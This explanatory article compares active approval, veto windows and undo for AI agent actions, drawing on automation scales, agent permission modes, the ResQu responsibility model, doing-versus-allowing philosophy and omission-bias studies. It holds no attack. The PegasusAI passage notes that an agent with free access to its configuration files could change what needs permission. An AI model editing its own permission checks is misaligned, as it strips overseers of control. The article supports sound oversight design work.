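# Active Approval, Veto Windows and Undo for AI Agent Actions

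## What are active approval, veto windows and undo?

Active approval, veto windows and undo are three ways of giving a person control over what an AI agent does. Under active approval, the agent waits for a yes before it acts. With a veto window, the agent announces an action and takes it unless the person objects in time. With undo, the agent acts at once, and the person can reverse the action or repair its effects afterwards. Designers who choose among them trade speed against safety, because an agent gets little done if a person must confirm every step but can do damage in seconds if nobody checks it. People may also feel less responsible for a bad action they let through by saying nothing than for one they approved by clicking "yes". Whether they do is a separate question from which design stops more bad actions.

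Here, an AI agent is a language model that can take actions as well as write. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) describes its core as a model that runs tools in a loop until it meets a stopping condition. On each pass, the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. The tool may be a web search, a command on a computer, a payment system or an email program. Searches rarely hurt anyone, but sending, deleting and paying can, so designers have to decide when to involve a person in these actions.

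### One email, three designs

Suppose a sales manager at a wholesaler asks an agent to email the new price list to the firm's 200 customers. The same folder holds an internal version with nearly the same name and an extra column showing what the firm pays its suppliers. The agent attaches the internal version, and the draft is ready at 2:00 p.m.

With active approval, also known as confirm-before-execute, a box appears on the manager's screen showing the subject line, the number of recipients, the name of the attachment and two buttons, "Send" and "Cancel". The email isn't sent until she presses "Send". If she is in a meeting until four, the draft waits until then, and if she never answers, it is never sent. A slow answer therefore delays the email even when the agent has picked the right file. The wrong file is sent only if she approves it, which she may well do if she doesn't read the file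 name.

With a veto window, or timed auto-execute, she sees the same details and a 60-second countdown. The email goes out at 2:01 unless she presses "Stop". If it goes out, the mail log looks the same whether she was at lunch, was busy in another program, or read the notice and found nothing wrong with it.

With undo, the email leaves at 2:00 and the notice tells her that it has gone. Silence leaves things as they are. If she spots the mistake at 2:05 she can act on it, but messages that have reached 200 inboxes mostly stay there, so what she gets is closer to repair than to reversal: a second email with the right file and a request to delete the first. (Some mail programs have an "undo" button that works by holding the message back for a few seconds. Whatever the label, that is a veto window.)

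A manager who reads the file name and knows what it means will keep the supplier prices inside the firm under either active approval or a veto window. The two designs lead to different results when she doesn't answer. A system's default on silence is what it does in that case.

### Sheridan and Verplank's scale

Engineers drew these distinctions long before language models existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles, introduced a ten-level scale of automation that people still use. The levels below follow the version in Cummings and Mitchell's study of drone operators, *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. The right-hand column applies each level to the price list.

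| Level | What the computer does | The price-list email |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The manager finds the file and sends it herself |
| 2 | Lists all the options | She gets a list of every spreadsheet in the folder |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | She gets the two likely files |
| 4 | Suggests one option | She gets one suggested file, and sends the email herself |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Active approval |
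| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Veto window |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The email goes and she gets a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The email goes and she hears of it if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | The email goes and she may or may not hear of it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The email goes, whatever she thinks |

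Undo has no level of its own. Level 7 requires the computer to inform the manager of its action, but not to give her a way to reverse it. A design with undo adds a way to do so, which can work well or hardly at all.

Giving a whole system one number also makes little sense. Cummings and Mitchell point out that a drone has several layers of control, from keeping the aircraft stable to managing its weapons, and that each layer can be at a different level. Similarly, an agent that asks before it sends an email may read a thousand files without telling anybody.

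Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call the two middle designs management by consent and management by exception. *Automation Management Strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, defines consent as automation that cannot act until the pilot explicitly agrees, and exception as automation that can start actions by itself. The pilots strongly preferred consent, and most often gave control as the reason. Their preference moved toward exception when time was short, workload was high or the task was not critical. These stated preferences tell us little about which design the pilots would have handled better.

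Cummings and Mitchell equate management by exception with level 6, where the person gets a limited time to object beforehand. The definition in the pilot survey doesn't require any warning, so a level 7 system would fit it too. Findings about management by exception therefore apply to veto windows only if the experiment included one, as Cummings and Mitchell's did. In the most automated version of their simulation, one operator supervised four armed drones, and the computer armed and fired the weapons itself. Up to 30 seconds before each of these actions, a coloured box appeared beside the drone's timeline, yellow for arming and red for firing, and the operator could veto the action before it happened.

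A third set of terms comes from weapons policy. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites definitions that Human Rights Watch published in 2012. A weapon has a human "in the loop" if it uses force only on a human command, and a human "on the loop" if it can use force by itself while an operator oversees and can override it. By analogy, the sales manager is in the loop under active approval and on the loop under a veto window.

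DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the Department of Defense should stop using these terms, because whether someone is "in" or "on" the loop depends on where one draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if it covers driving the car, but only on it if it covers just keeping speed and distance. The sales manager ordered the mailing, so with a wide enough loop she is "in" it under all three designs. DiNapoli also objects that "in the loop" sets no standard for how much the human has to contribute, so a manager who clicks "Send" without looking is as much in the loop as one who opens the spreadsheet first.

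### Silence, time, information and reversal

A designer can set at least four things independently: what happens by default if the person doesn't respond, how long the person has, what the person sees, and whether anyone can reverse the action later. Some of the confusion about these designs comes from treating each one as a single package. For example, an experiment that compares an approval box with no deadline to a ten-second veto notice changes both the default and the time limit. If people catch fewer errors with the veto notice, either change could be the reason.

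Time limits cause the most confusion between active approval and veto windows, because a countdown looks the same whether the agent will act or cancel when it ends. Suppose the manager's approval box expires after ten minutes. If the agent then cancels the email, this is active approval with a time limit. If the agent sends it, the manager has a veto window, even if the buttons read "Approve" and "Reject".

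Several designs for agent control from 2026 come down on the side of refusal, or at least of not acting:

- *Right to History* (2026), a design for software that checks and records what agents do, treats an expired request exactly like a rejected one.
- In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), which is meant for companies, an expired request either ends the action or leaves it on hold, as the company prefers.
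- Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, built a checkpoint between an agent and its tools and tested it with 200 timeouts and emergency stops. All 200 ended in denial or further waiting.
- *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a security specification, recommends denial when an approval request times out. For actions on hold until more context arrives, it forbids execution on timeout altogether.

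*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is more permissive. If the user does not respond, it advises sending another reminder, aborting, or proceeding with a "safe default". That default could be saving the email as a draft, or even sending it if somebody has decided that sending is safe. In the second case, the approval request has in effect become a veto window.

*OpenPort Protocol* (2026) includes a "time-bounded auto-execute" feature, which lets an administrator allow an agent to use certain tools for a limited time, such as an hour, without asking for approval. The name sounds like a veto window, but the feature doesn't give anyone a chance to object to a particular action, such as sending an email.

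The information on the screen matters under every design. AARM requires that approvers have access to the full context of an action, and the *Hitchhiker's Guide* entry on approval requests lists what to show: the action, the agent's reason for it, what will change, and how to undo it. For the price list, "Send email to 200 recipients?" would not give the full context, though a product could plausibly show only that. Adding the file name would help, and a preview of the spreadsheet with the supplier column in view would help much more.

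Whether an action can be undone depends partly on the action itself and partly on how the system is designed. If the agent had sent a link to a file on the firm's own server, the manager could have swapped the file before most customers opened it. But it sent an attachment, which she cannot replace. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and, separately, by how much damage they do if they are wrong. Experts disagree on how to class an ordinary email. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* treats sending one as a recoverable action, which the agent may take first and report afterwards, while the worked example in Fatmi's paper holds an email for a decision. The guide reserves mandatory approval for actions like deleting data, moving money and publishing content, and a mailing to 200 customers is arguably closer to publishing than to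 a note to a colleague.

### What agents use in late 2026

Active approval is common in products, but other controls are about as common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 could ask the user to approve individual actions. Sixteen let users set boundaries in advance, such as which folders the agent may touch, and 14 let users write rules for the agent. The survey counted the controls that products offer, not how many users have approval requests switched on.

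Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how far the two can differ. As of early December 2026, Claude Code Docs' *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes, none of which is a timed veto. In Manual mode, the agent stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, which is active approval. But new sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now normally start in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the user's place, and actions that pass run without asking the user. Another mode lets file edits through without a prompt, and one is for planning before any edits. A mode for unattended scripts denies any action that would otherwise have prompted a question, so refusal is the default when no one is there to answer. The last mode skips nearly all checks, and the documentation recommends it only for isolated machines.

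Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system relies on a model alone to judge whether an action is safe. Auto mode comes close to doing so, but it does not automatically approve a few kinds of action, such as certain dangerous deletions.

Other systems require a person's approval by default. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where agents help scientists run large computations. The platform has three settings, assist, approve and autopilot, and starts in approve. The agent can edit files in the user's own project without asking, but it needs approval to submit a computation or to write elsewhere in the user's home directory. The second rule exists because an agent with free access to its own configuration files could change what it needs permission for. The developers have not moved any class of action to autopilot.

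Some agents offer neither approval nor a veto. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user, who is an "approver" or an "observer" at the two highest levels. The observer can read the activity logs and has an emergency off switch. Unlike a veto window, the switch stops the whole agent, and the agent doesn't announce what it will do next. The sales manager would have to notice the email herself and then shut the agent down.

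### Felt, causal and role responsibility

If the supplier prices do reach the customers, people may mean different things when they ask whether the manager was responsible. Felt responsibility is how responsible she considers herself for the outcome. Causal responsibility is how much her decision contributed to it. Role responsibility is the set of duties that came with her task of overseeing the agent.

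These can differ. Suppose she was at lunch when the 60 seconds ran out. She may feel that the agent sent the email and she had no part in it, though pressing "Stop" would have prevented it. Her duties depend on what the firm asked of her. If it told her to watch the agent's outgoing mail, she was supposed to be at the screen at 2:00. If it didn't, somebody still decided that 60 seconds would be enough.

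## Does failing to veto contribute less to a harm than approving it?

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) offers a way to calculate how much a person contributes to what an automated system does. By this measure, someone who reads every notice and decides each time contributes as much by letting an action run as by approving it. The two contributions are no longer equal if the person is sometimes away from the screen. Even for someone who never leaves it, philosophers disagree about whether letting a harm happen is as bad as doing it.

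### How the ResQu model works

In the model, a machine classifies something and a person makes the final decision. In Douer and Meyer's example, a weapon system detects an object and classifies it as a target or as "noise", meaning something that only resembles a target. The operator combines this classification, Y, with whatever she can observe herself and decides whether to attack. The outcome, Z, is whether the attack happens. For an office agent, Y is whether the agent proposes an action and Z is whether the action runs.

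Uncertainty about the outcome is measurable as entropy, a quantity from information theory:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 97% of the time has about 0.19 bits, and one that always lands heads has none. The conditional entropy H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about Z that remains for someone who already knows Y. Douer and Meyer define the person's causal responsibility as the share that remains:

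$$Resp(Z) = \frac{H(Z|Y)}{H(Z)}$$

The operator's share is 0 if she always follows the machine, because Y then determines Z, and 1 if she ignores it entirely, because Y then provides no information about Z.

Douer and Meyer apply the formula both to an operator in the loop (active approval) and to one on the loop (a veto window). In both cases she chooses between the same two outcomes with the same information. The only difference is whether she must respond actively to carry out her choice or can do so by staying passive. The formula doesn't account for that difference, so it gives the same result for active approval and a veto window.

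Approving an action and failing to veto it can both contribute little to a harm. The standard measure of how well a detector tells targets from noise is the distance between their average signals, in standard deviations. Douer and Meyer assume a rational operator who knows how good the machine is and wants what its designers want. Her share of the contribution then falls below 20% once the machine is more than twice as good as she is by this measure, and is close to zero at three times. If the two are equally good, her share is 40 to 60% when both are accurate and 60 to 80% when both are poor, because she has little reason to rely on a poor machine.

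Different priorities push her share back up. In one of their examples the machine discriminates three times as well as the operator, and her share is under 10%. It rises to 40 to 50% if her threshold for attacking is more than ten times higher or lower than the machine's. A manager who minds leaks much more than her agent does will likewise overrule it more often, under either design. (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) takes up how the calculated share compares with what people do and feel.)

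### A worked example

Suppose an agent proposes an action in half of all cases. The person lets 97% of the proposals run, stops the other 3%, and never starts an action that the agent hasn't proposed.

- The action runs in 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.485 of all cases. H(Z) is therefore −0.485 log₂ 0.485 − 0.515 log₂ 0.515, or about 0.999 bits.
- When the agent proposes the action, the remaining uncertainty is −0.97 log₂ 0.97 − 0.03 log₂ 0.03, or about 0.194 bits.
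- When it doesn't, the action never runs, so the remaining uncertainty is 0.
- H(Z|Y) is the average of the two: 0.5 × 0.194 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.097 bits.
- Resp(Z) is 0.097 / 0.999, or about 0.10.

The calculation uses only how often actions run, so it gives 0.10 whether the person pressed "Send" 97% of the time or let 97% of the countdowns finish. Resp(Z) measures how much influence she has, not how well she uses it, so it is also 0.10 whether the 3% she stopped were the worst proposals or a random selection.

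It is also an average, so if she approves everything, her share is 0, even though under active approval none of those actions could have run without her yes. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, acknowledge that the average cannot be calculated for a single event, such as one leaked price list. One of the measures they propose instead scores how reasonable the person's choice was, given what she knew. The best available choice scores 1, and a choice whose expected value is three units lower scores e⁻³, or about 0.05. A manager who has seen the supplier column gets the same poor score for pressing "Send" as for ignoring the countdown, provided the consequences are equally bad.

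### What silence can mean

All of this assumes that the person made a choice that can be scored, but under a veto window, silence may mean agreement, inattention or absence. In Douer and Meyer's model, the person decides every case. The model also leaves out time, including how long a decision takes, and assumes that people's behaviour stays stable, although their behaviour changes if they tire.

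Absence alone is enough to pull the designs apart. Suppose the manager misses half of the proposals, at random, and still lets 97% run when she is there. Putting her absences through the same formula, which goes beyond what Douer and Meyer built it for, gives these values:

| Case | Proposals that run | H(Z) given Y, in bits | H(Z), in bits | Resp(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always there, either design | 97% | 0.097 | 0.999 | 0.10 |
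| Away half the time, active approval | 48.5% | 0.500 | 0.799 | 0.63 |
| Away half the time, veto window | 98.5% | 0.056 | 1.000 | 0.06 |

The tenfold gap comes from her lunch breaks. Her absence blocks the email under active approval, so whether she is in the room has a large effect on what happens. It changes very little under a veto window, because she would have let nearly everything through anyway. "Responsibility" is a strange word for the 0.63, since much of it doesn't reflect any judgement. But the two designs clearly no longer give her the same influence.

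Records of which actions ran don't show whether a manager read a notice and chose not to veto, or never read it. A manager who reads every notice and vetoes 3% leaves the same totals as one who reads a tenth of them and vetoes 30% of those. Both score 0.10, but the second manager let nine out of ten emails go out unread. Active approval has a related weakness, since a click doesn't prove that anyone read the email, but it does show that someone was present.

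Douer and Meyer put the human contribution at zero for a single event that the system dictated entirely, such as a car braking without the driver's involvement. An email that goes out while the manager is at lunch looks similar, except that she had the power to stop it and perhaps a duty to be at her desk. Whether an unused power counts as a contribution is a philosophical question.

### Are omissions causes?

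Now suppose the manager was at her desk, saw the supplier column and let the 60 seconds pass. On a simple theory of causation, one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. If she had pressed "Stop", the prices would have stayed inside the firm, so on this theory her failure to press it caused the leak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* notes that most widely accepted theories of causation also treat such failures as causes, so a person who doesn't water the houseplants is a cause of their death.

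Beebee (2004) argues that this counts far too many omissions as causes. If Flora stops watering her neighbour's orchids and they die, people say that her omission killed them. The orchids would also have lived if a stranger on the other side of the world had watered them, but nobody calls the stranger's omission a cause. Flora differs from the stranger in that she usually watered them. In another example, an old tree falls on some rare flowers, and people blame the park ranger because inspecting the tree was the ranger's job. Beebee argues that whether one event causes another can't depend on human habits and rules about who ought to do what, and concludes that no omission is ever a cause. Dowe, in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, takes a similar view and calls such cases "quasi-causation".

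The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out that pulling the trigger of many guns works by removing a barrier that was holding the mechanism back. If the absence of a barrier can't be a link in a causal chain, as this view holds, then people who shoot others with such guns don't cause their deaths, which is very hard to accept. An approval button can work like a trigger. The email is finished, the software is holding it back, and the click releases it. Someone who denies that failing to veto is a cause may therefore have to deny that approving is a cause.

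This dispute matters less than it seems. Beebee accepts that omissions explain things, so she can agree that the prices leaked because the manager didn't press "Stop". She denies only that the omission caused the leak. Both sides must also explain why people pick out the manager's omission rather than that of a colleague who could have unplugged the router. Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2017), in *Cause by Omission and Norm*, argue that people do so because of norms, and support the argument with experiments. If so, a firm that gives someone the job of watching the agent also decides whose failure to act people will later call the cause.

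### Doing harm and allowing it

Many philosophers think that even if an omission is a cause, doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, observes that most people in rich countries allow others to die of starvation abroad. She writes that there is surely something wrong with this, but that it would be nonsense to equate it with sending them poisoned food. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, grounds the distinction in rights. He argues that if others could injure a man whenever they would gain more than he would lose, his body would in effect belong to the community. For it to be his, his refusal must be able to outweigh other people's greater needs.

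The philosopher Alan Donagan distinguishes doing something from allowing it by asking what would have happened if the person had been asleep. Under a veto window, the email would still have gone out if the manager had been asleep, so by this test she merely allowed it. Under active approval, it would not have gone out, so she did it by pressing "Send".

Donagan's test goes wrong when there is a backup. Suppose the manager pressed "Send", but a deputy would have pressed it if she had dozed off. The leak would have happened without her, so by the test she merely allowed it, although she pressed the button herself. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett has a deeper objection. A sleeping manager has nothing to do with the leak, but one who is awake could have prevented it and didn't, which is a fact about how she used her powers. Bennett therefore calls it a muddle to infer that her being awake adds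 nothing to her responsibility because the email would have gone out with her asleep.

Bennett instead says that a person does harm, roughly, if most of the ways she could have behaved would have avoided it, and allows harm if most would not. By this test, too, approving the action does harm and failing to veto it allows harm, because most things a manager might do at 2:00, such as answering the phone, neither approve nor veto anything. But Bennett thinks this distinction has no moral weight in itself, and that the difficulty of avoiding the harm matters instead. Harms that people allow are usually harder to avoid. A manager who has read the notice can prevent the leak with one click under a veto window and no clicks under active approval, so by this standard the designs barely differ. They differ more for a manager who would have had to sit at her screen all afternoon to catch the notice.

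Defenders of the doctrine can agree about the ordinary case. Quinn's claim is about justification, and he allows that an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die can be equally bad. A manager who sees the supplier column and has no reason to let the email go out isn't justified in either approving it or failing to veto it. The doctrine makes a difference only if she has a reason to let the email go out despite the leak. Suppose the same email warns customers about a contaminated product and there is no time to fix the attachment. If approving is doing and not vetoing is allowing, the warning might justify letting the countdown finish but not pressing "Send". That is hard to believe, because the email, the manager's knowledge and the customers are the same in both cases.

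Foot's categories don't clearly separate the designs either. She recognises two main kinds of allowing. One is forbearing to prevent something already under way, which fits the unused veto. The other is removing an obstacle that holds events back, which fits the click on "Send" rather well. She treats giving permission as a special case and sets it aside because it involves authority, but clicking an approval button is arguably giving permission.

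### Does a duty to watch remove the difference?

Foot writes that a man can murder his child by letting it starve as well as by poisoning it, and the law agrees. An actor who fails to turn up for a performance spoils it rather than allowing it to be spoiled. By the same reasoning, an employee whose job is to stop bad emails can't excuse himself by saying he did nothing.

But Foot also gives the best argument that failing to veto still differs from approving. Even the strictest duty to help weighs less than the duty not to harm, so a parent may not commit murder to get food for starving children. Someone with a duty to watch is blameworthy for staying silent, but their silence is still an omission. The difference will seldom matter in an office, where stopping an email rarely requires hurting anyone else.

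The manager in the example has more than a duty to watch, because she started the agent. Quinn describes a passenger on a train that is taking him to rescue five people. He sees someone on the track and could pull the emergency cord, but doesn't because he wants to reach the five. Quinn counts this as doing harm, because the passenger controls the train and deliberately has it continue for his own purposes. A manager who notices the supplier column but doesn't veto the mailing because she wants it out today is in much the same position. A manager who never looked is in a different position, because she formed no intention about that file.

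In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard thinks Quinn's conditions are too narrow. A driver whose car skids towards a pedestrian, and who is too distracted or frightened to swerve, does not intend what the car does. People still say that he ran the pedestrian over, because they treat the car as an extension of his body. On that view, the distracted manager has also sent the email. However, Woollard doubts that this applies to driverless cars, because nobody relates to one quite as a driver does to an ordinary car. Society may have to decide by convention whose action the car's behaviour counts as. An office agent that picks its own attachments raises the same difficulty.

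Some cases may also fall between doing and allowing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a poisoner who puts a lethal dose in a teapot in the morning and can still warn the victim in the afternoon. Keeping quiet isn't a second poisoning, but it seems worse than failing to help a stranger, because the poisoner ought to warn her victim even if she could save five other people from drowning instead. The manager's case is much milder because she meant no harm when she ordered the mailing, but she too would be failing to stop something she had started. A colleague who watches the countdown for an agent that somebody else started has a better claim to have merely allowed the leak. If watching was his job, he is closer to the actor who didn't turn up.

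## Why do people judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions?

Many people think it is worse to harm someone by acting than by failing to act, even if the harm and the intention are the same. Psychologists call this omission bias, and it seems to have several sources. People see an action as more of a cause than an omission, as better evidence of bad intent, and as a bigger departure from what is normal. They may also deliberately choose to harm by omission because others punish omissions less. None of this research involved AI agents, but two teams ran experiments with a countdown that worked much like a veto window.

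### The classic experiments

Suppose flu will kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine prevents the flu but kills some children itself. Parents who only want their child to survive should accept the vaccine as long as it kills fewer than 10 in 10,000. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, asked people for the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Most answered well below 9 in 10,000, according to a summary by Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*. These reluctant respondents set their limit at about 5 on average. At that limit, a parent would refuse a vaccine that killed 6 children in 10,000 and leave the child exposed to a flu that killed 10. Some people would accept no risk from the vaccine at all.

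People were much less reluctant to vaccinate when they learned that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the flu anyway. They were more reluctant when they heard that only a certain risk group could die from the vaccine, even though the overall risk was the same and no test was available to show who belonged to the group.

Connolly and Reb dispute that such studies show either an omission or a bias in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) summarise the objections in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*. Asking people what death rate they would tolerate is a complicated way to find out whether they would vaccinate, and some people may refuse to consider any option that carries a risk of death.

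*Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) used simpler stories. In one, John, a club tennis player, is about to play the star Ivan Lendl in a final. At dinner the night before, John knows that the house salad dressing contains cayenne pepper, which Ivan is allergic to. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it himself and John says nothing. In both, Ivan gets ill and John wins.

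Of the 57 students who rated John's behaviour, 37 (65%) thought his silence was less immoral than his recommendation, and only one thought the opposite. In a second story, a witness to a car accident wants to protect the guilty driver, who lives in her town. She either lies to the police or tells them nothing, and either way the innocent driver is fined. Her silence was rated less immoral than her lie by 39 students (68%), and more immoral by none. About a third of the students saw no difference, and among those who did, the average gap was about 28 points on a 100-point scale.

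John stays silent, like a manager who sees the supplier column and lets the countdown finish, but John wants the harm and the manager at most tolerates it.

### How large is the bias?

Each of those students read all the endings side by side, which may have drawn attention to the difference between them. Jamison and colleagues repeated the experiment with 313 Americans who each read only one ending of each story. People who read about an action still rated it as more immoral than others rated the omission, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the accident story. They also awarded the victim more compensation, the study's measure of responsibility, by 0.40 to 0.53 standard deviations.

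The bias extends beyond physical harm. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012) had 151 students rate twelve offenses, each committed once by action and once by omission. On a scale where a stabbing that causes injury scored 20, injuring someone scored 20 by action and 12 by omission, and stealing $20 scored 10 and 5. The gap was statistically significant for every offense except marijuana use, where it was small. Students who rated the omissions first showed the bias for all twelve offenses, but those who rated the actions first showed none for four of them, including littering and euthanasia.

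Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 49 effects from 21 samples in 13 articles. The average effect was g = 0.45 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. Suppose one group rates an action, another rates the matching omission, and both sets of ratings follow a bell curve. If g is 0.45, a random person from the first group will give a harsher rating than a random person from the second about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to 54% and 71%, so the average bias could be slight or fairly large.

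Individual studies vary more than that interval suggests. *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, an earlier poster by the same team, found an average effect of 0.80, and about 94% of the variation between its results was not due to chance. Studies that find an effect may also be more likely to be published. Tests for this bias in the 2022 analysis gave mixed results, but the effect remained after most of the corrections.

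The bias was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. People may therefore blame a manager less for failing to veto a harmful email than for approving it, even if they would not be much more willing to let the email through than to approve it themselves.

### Causation and intent

Many of the students who judged John's silence less harshly explained that he hadn't caused Ivan's illness. Of the 26 who showed the bias and gave clear answers about causation, 22 said that John played a larger causal role when he recommended the dressing, and that this justified their ratings. Of the 15 who showed no bias, 9 said that his causal role was the same in both endings.

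These answers don't establish whether people judged causation or blame first. Someone who has decided to blame John more for speaking up may then describe him as more of a cause. The replication found a smaller difference in causation, of 0.21 to 0.27 standard deviations, but it doesn't settle the order either, because its question was whether John *understood* that his behaviour would affect Ivan, which is more about foresight than causation.

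Many people judge harm in a way that is close to Donagan's test, which asks whether the harm would have happened if the person had been asleep. Spranca and colleagues showed this by changing one feature of a story at a time. In one story, a soldier wants to miss a radio message that would send him on a difficult mission. In one version, the antenna already points the wrong way and he leaves it alone. In another, his body is blocking the antenna and he stays where he is. Both are omissions, but the message would have got through without him only in the second. Of 27 people, 14 judged the second worse, and none judged the first worse. The study also compared two actions: stepping away from an antenna that worked only when he stood beside it, and turning a working antenna the wrong way. Again, 14 people judged the case in which the message would have got through without him, turning the working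 antenna, more harshly.

If this carries over to AI agents, people will blame the manager more for approving the email than for failing to veto it, because the leak would happen in her absence under a veto window but not under active approval.

Another reason to excuse an omission is that something else obviously caused the harm, such as Ivan's own choice of dressing. But the agent picks the wrong file under both active approval and a veto window, so its mistake may excuse a careless click on "Send" as well as a missed veto.

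Intent matters too. Recommending the dressing takes some effort and suggests that John really wants to win, while his silence could be hesitation. In the replication, where each reader saw only one ending, people rated John's action as more intentional than his omission by 0.28 standard deviations, and the gap for the witness was 0.58.

To keep John's intention the same whether he spoke or stayed silent, Spranca and colleagues wrote a version in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it himself. Of 36 people, 33 said that John's intention was the same as when he recommended it. Ten of those 33 (30%) still considered the recommendation more immoral, and none considered the silence more immoral. So intent doesn't explain all of the bias, but it may explain some, because the share was much higher in the original story, at 65%. The comparison is rough, since the new version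 also left out what happened to Ivan and asked the question differently.

Readers of these stories know what John was thinking. But after a countdown ends, the manager may be the only person who knows whether she read the notice, so others can much more easily assume that she meant no harm.

### What people consider normal

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986 that people react more strongly to events with abnormal causes, and that actions usually seem less normal than omissions. People can more easily imagine not having taken an action than taking one they never took.

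Baron and Ritov tested this with 62 students in Israel. In their scenario, two shareholders ended the year with the same profit, 4,000 shekels less than they could have made. One had switched to a different company's shares, and the other had considered switching but didn't. 42 students (68%) thought the one who had done nothing felt better. When both shareholders instead got the better of the two possible outcomes, a small majority thought the one who had switched felt better, but this could have been chance.

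"Normal" could mean that a person does nothing or that things stay as they are. In the shares example, doing nothing also keeps things as they are. With a veto window, doing nothing lets the email go out, and the person has to press "Stop" to keep things as they are. In *Status-quo and omission biases*, Ritov and Baron used scenarios like this, in which change happens unless somebody acts. People still preferred inaction. They also reacted more strongly to bad outcomes of actions than to those of omissions, whether or not the action preserved the status quo.

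This suggests a disadvantage of veto windows. A manager who stops a good mailing has taken an action that she may regret and may have to explain, whereas she can let a bad one go out by doing nothing. Under active approval, the same reluctance to act keeps the mailing from going out. How often people veto harmful actions also depends on default effects and on whether they notice the problem.

### Regret and earlier mistakes

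Regret doesn't always match blame. In the replication of the tennis and accident stories, people thought that John and the witness would regret their omissions slightly more than their actions. Jamison and colleagues suggest that readers may have imagined schemers who wished they had pursued their goal more directly. Another possibility is that readers didn't want to credit the worse offender with remorse. Readers were guessing at the feelings of people who had meant to do harm, so their answers are weak evidence of how a manager would feel after an honest mistake.

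A bad experience can also make action seem normal. Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020), in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, describe 2002 experiments by Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues in which a loss came before the decision, so people expected some response. The usual tendency to regret actions more than inaction became much weaker and sometimes reversed. By the same logic, a manager whose agent leaked prices last month may feel worse about letting a second countdown run out than about approving a second bad email.

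*Decision avoidance and post-decision regret* (2023) pooled 59 effects from 13 papers on ways of avoiding a decision, including doing nothing, postponing the choice and leaving it to someone else. On average, regret was 0.23 standard deviations lower with avoidance, but the difference was not statistically significant. The meta-analysis found more regret when people avoided a decision after avoidance had already turned out badly.

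Judgments also depend on what people learn afterwards. Ritov and Baron (1995), in *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, asked participants about a decision to change a production process. Participants considered changing it better than leaving it alone if the decision maker didn't know the outcome, or knew only that it was an improvement. If the decision maker learned that the other option would have turned out even better, participants considered the change worse. After a leak, people likewise know what would have happened if the user had pressed the other button.

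Firms often share oversight among several people. *Do we regret group actions more than group inactions?* (2025) studied regret over group decisions, using the 2024 stalemate in the US Congress over aid to Ukraine. Its three experiments had mixed results, but the pooled data showed slightly more regret when Congress had decided actively than when it had decided passively.

### Running out the clock

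DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011), in *The Omission Strategy*, argue that people choose omissions because they expect others to condemn them less. In their online game, one player, the taker, had 15 seconds to take either 10 or 90 cents of another player's dollar. If time ran out, the taker automatically received 85 cents and the dollar's owner was left with nothing, so both were worse off than if the taker had taken 90 cents.

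Even so, 28% of the takers let the clock run out. When a third player could punish the taker by deducting up to 30 cents, 51% let it run out. In a second experiment, which added the option of an even split, the share rose from 21% without punishment to 49% with it. The third players were more lenient toward takers who let the clock run out. In the first experiment, they deducted about 14 cents for running out the clock and 21 cents for taking 90 cents.

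In a follow-up, takers could get the 85 cents only by choosing it. Few did so, whether or not they could be punished, and those who did lost about 30 cents. The owners were less forgiving of omissions than the third players were, and rated letting the time run out about as wrong as taking 90 cents.

But the game doesn't prove that the takers were calculating. After punishment, they earned about 71 cents on average by running out the clock and 69 cents by taking 90 cents. When asked afterwards, players expected the deductions to differ by only 2 cents, which would have made running out the clock about 3 cents worse. Some takers may have wanted to avoid disapproval as well as the deduction. Others may have been too slow, since the exact amounts appeared only when the clock started and the threat of punishment gave them more to think about.

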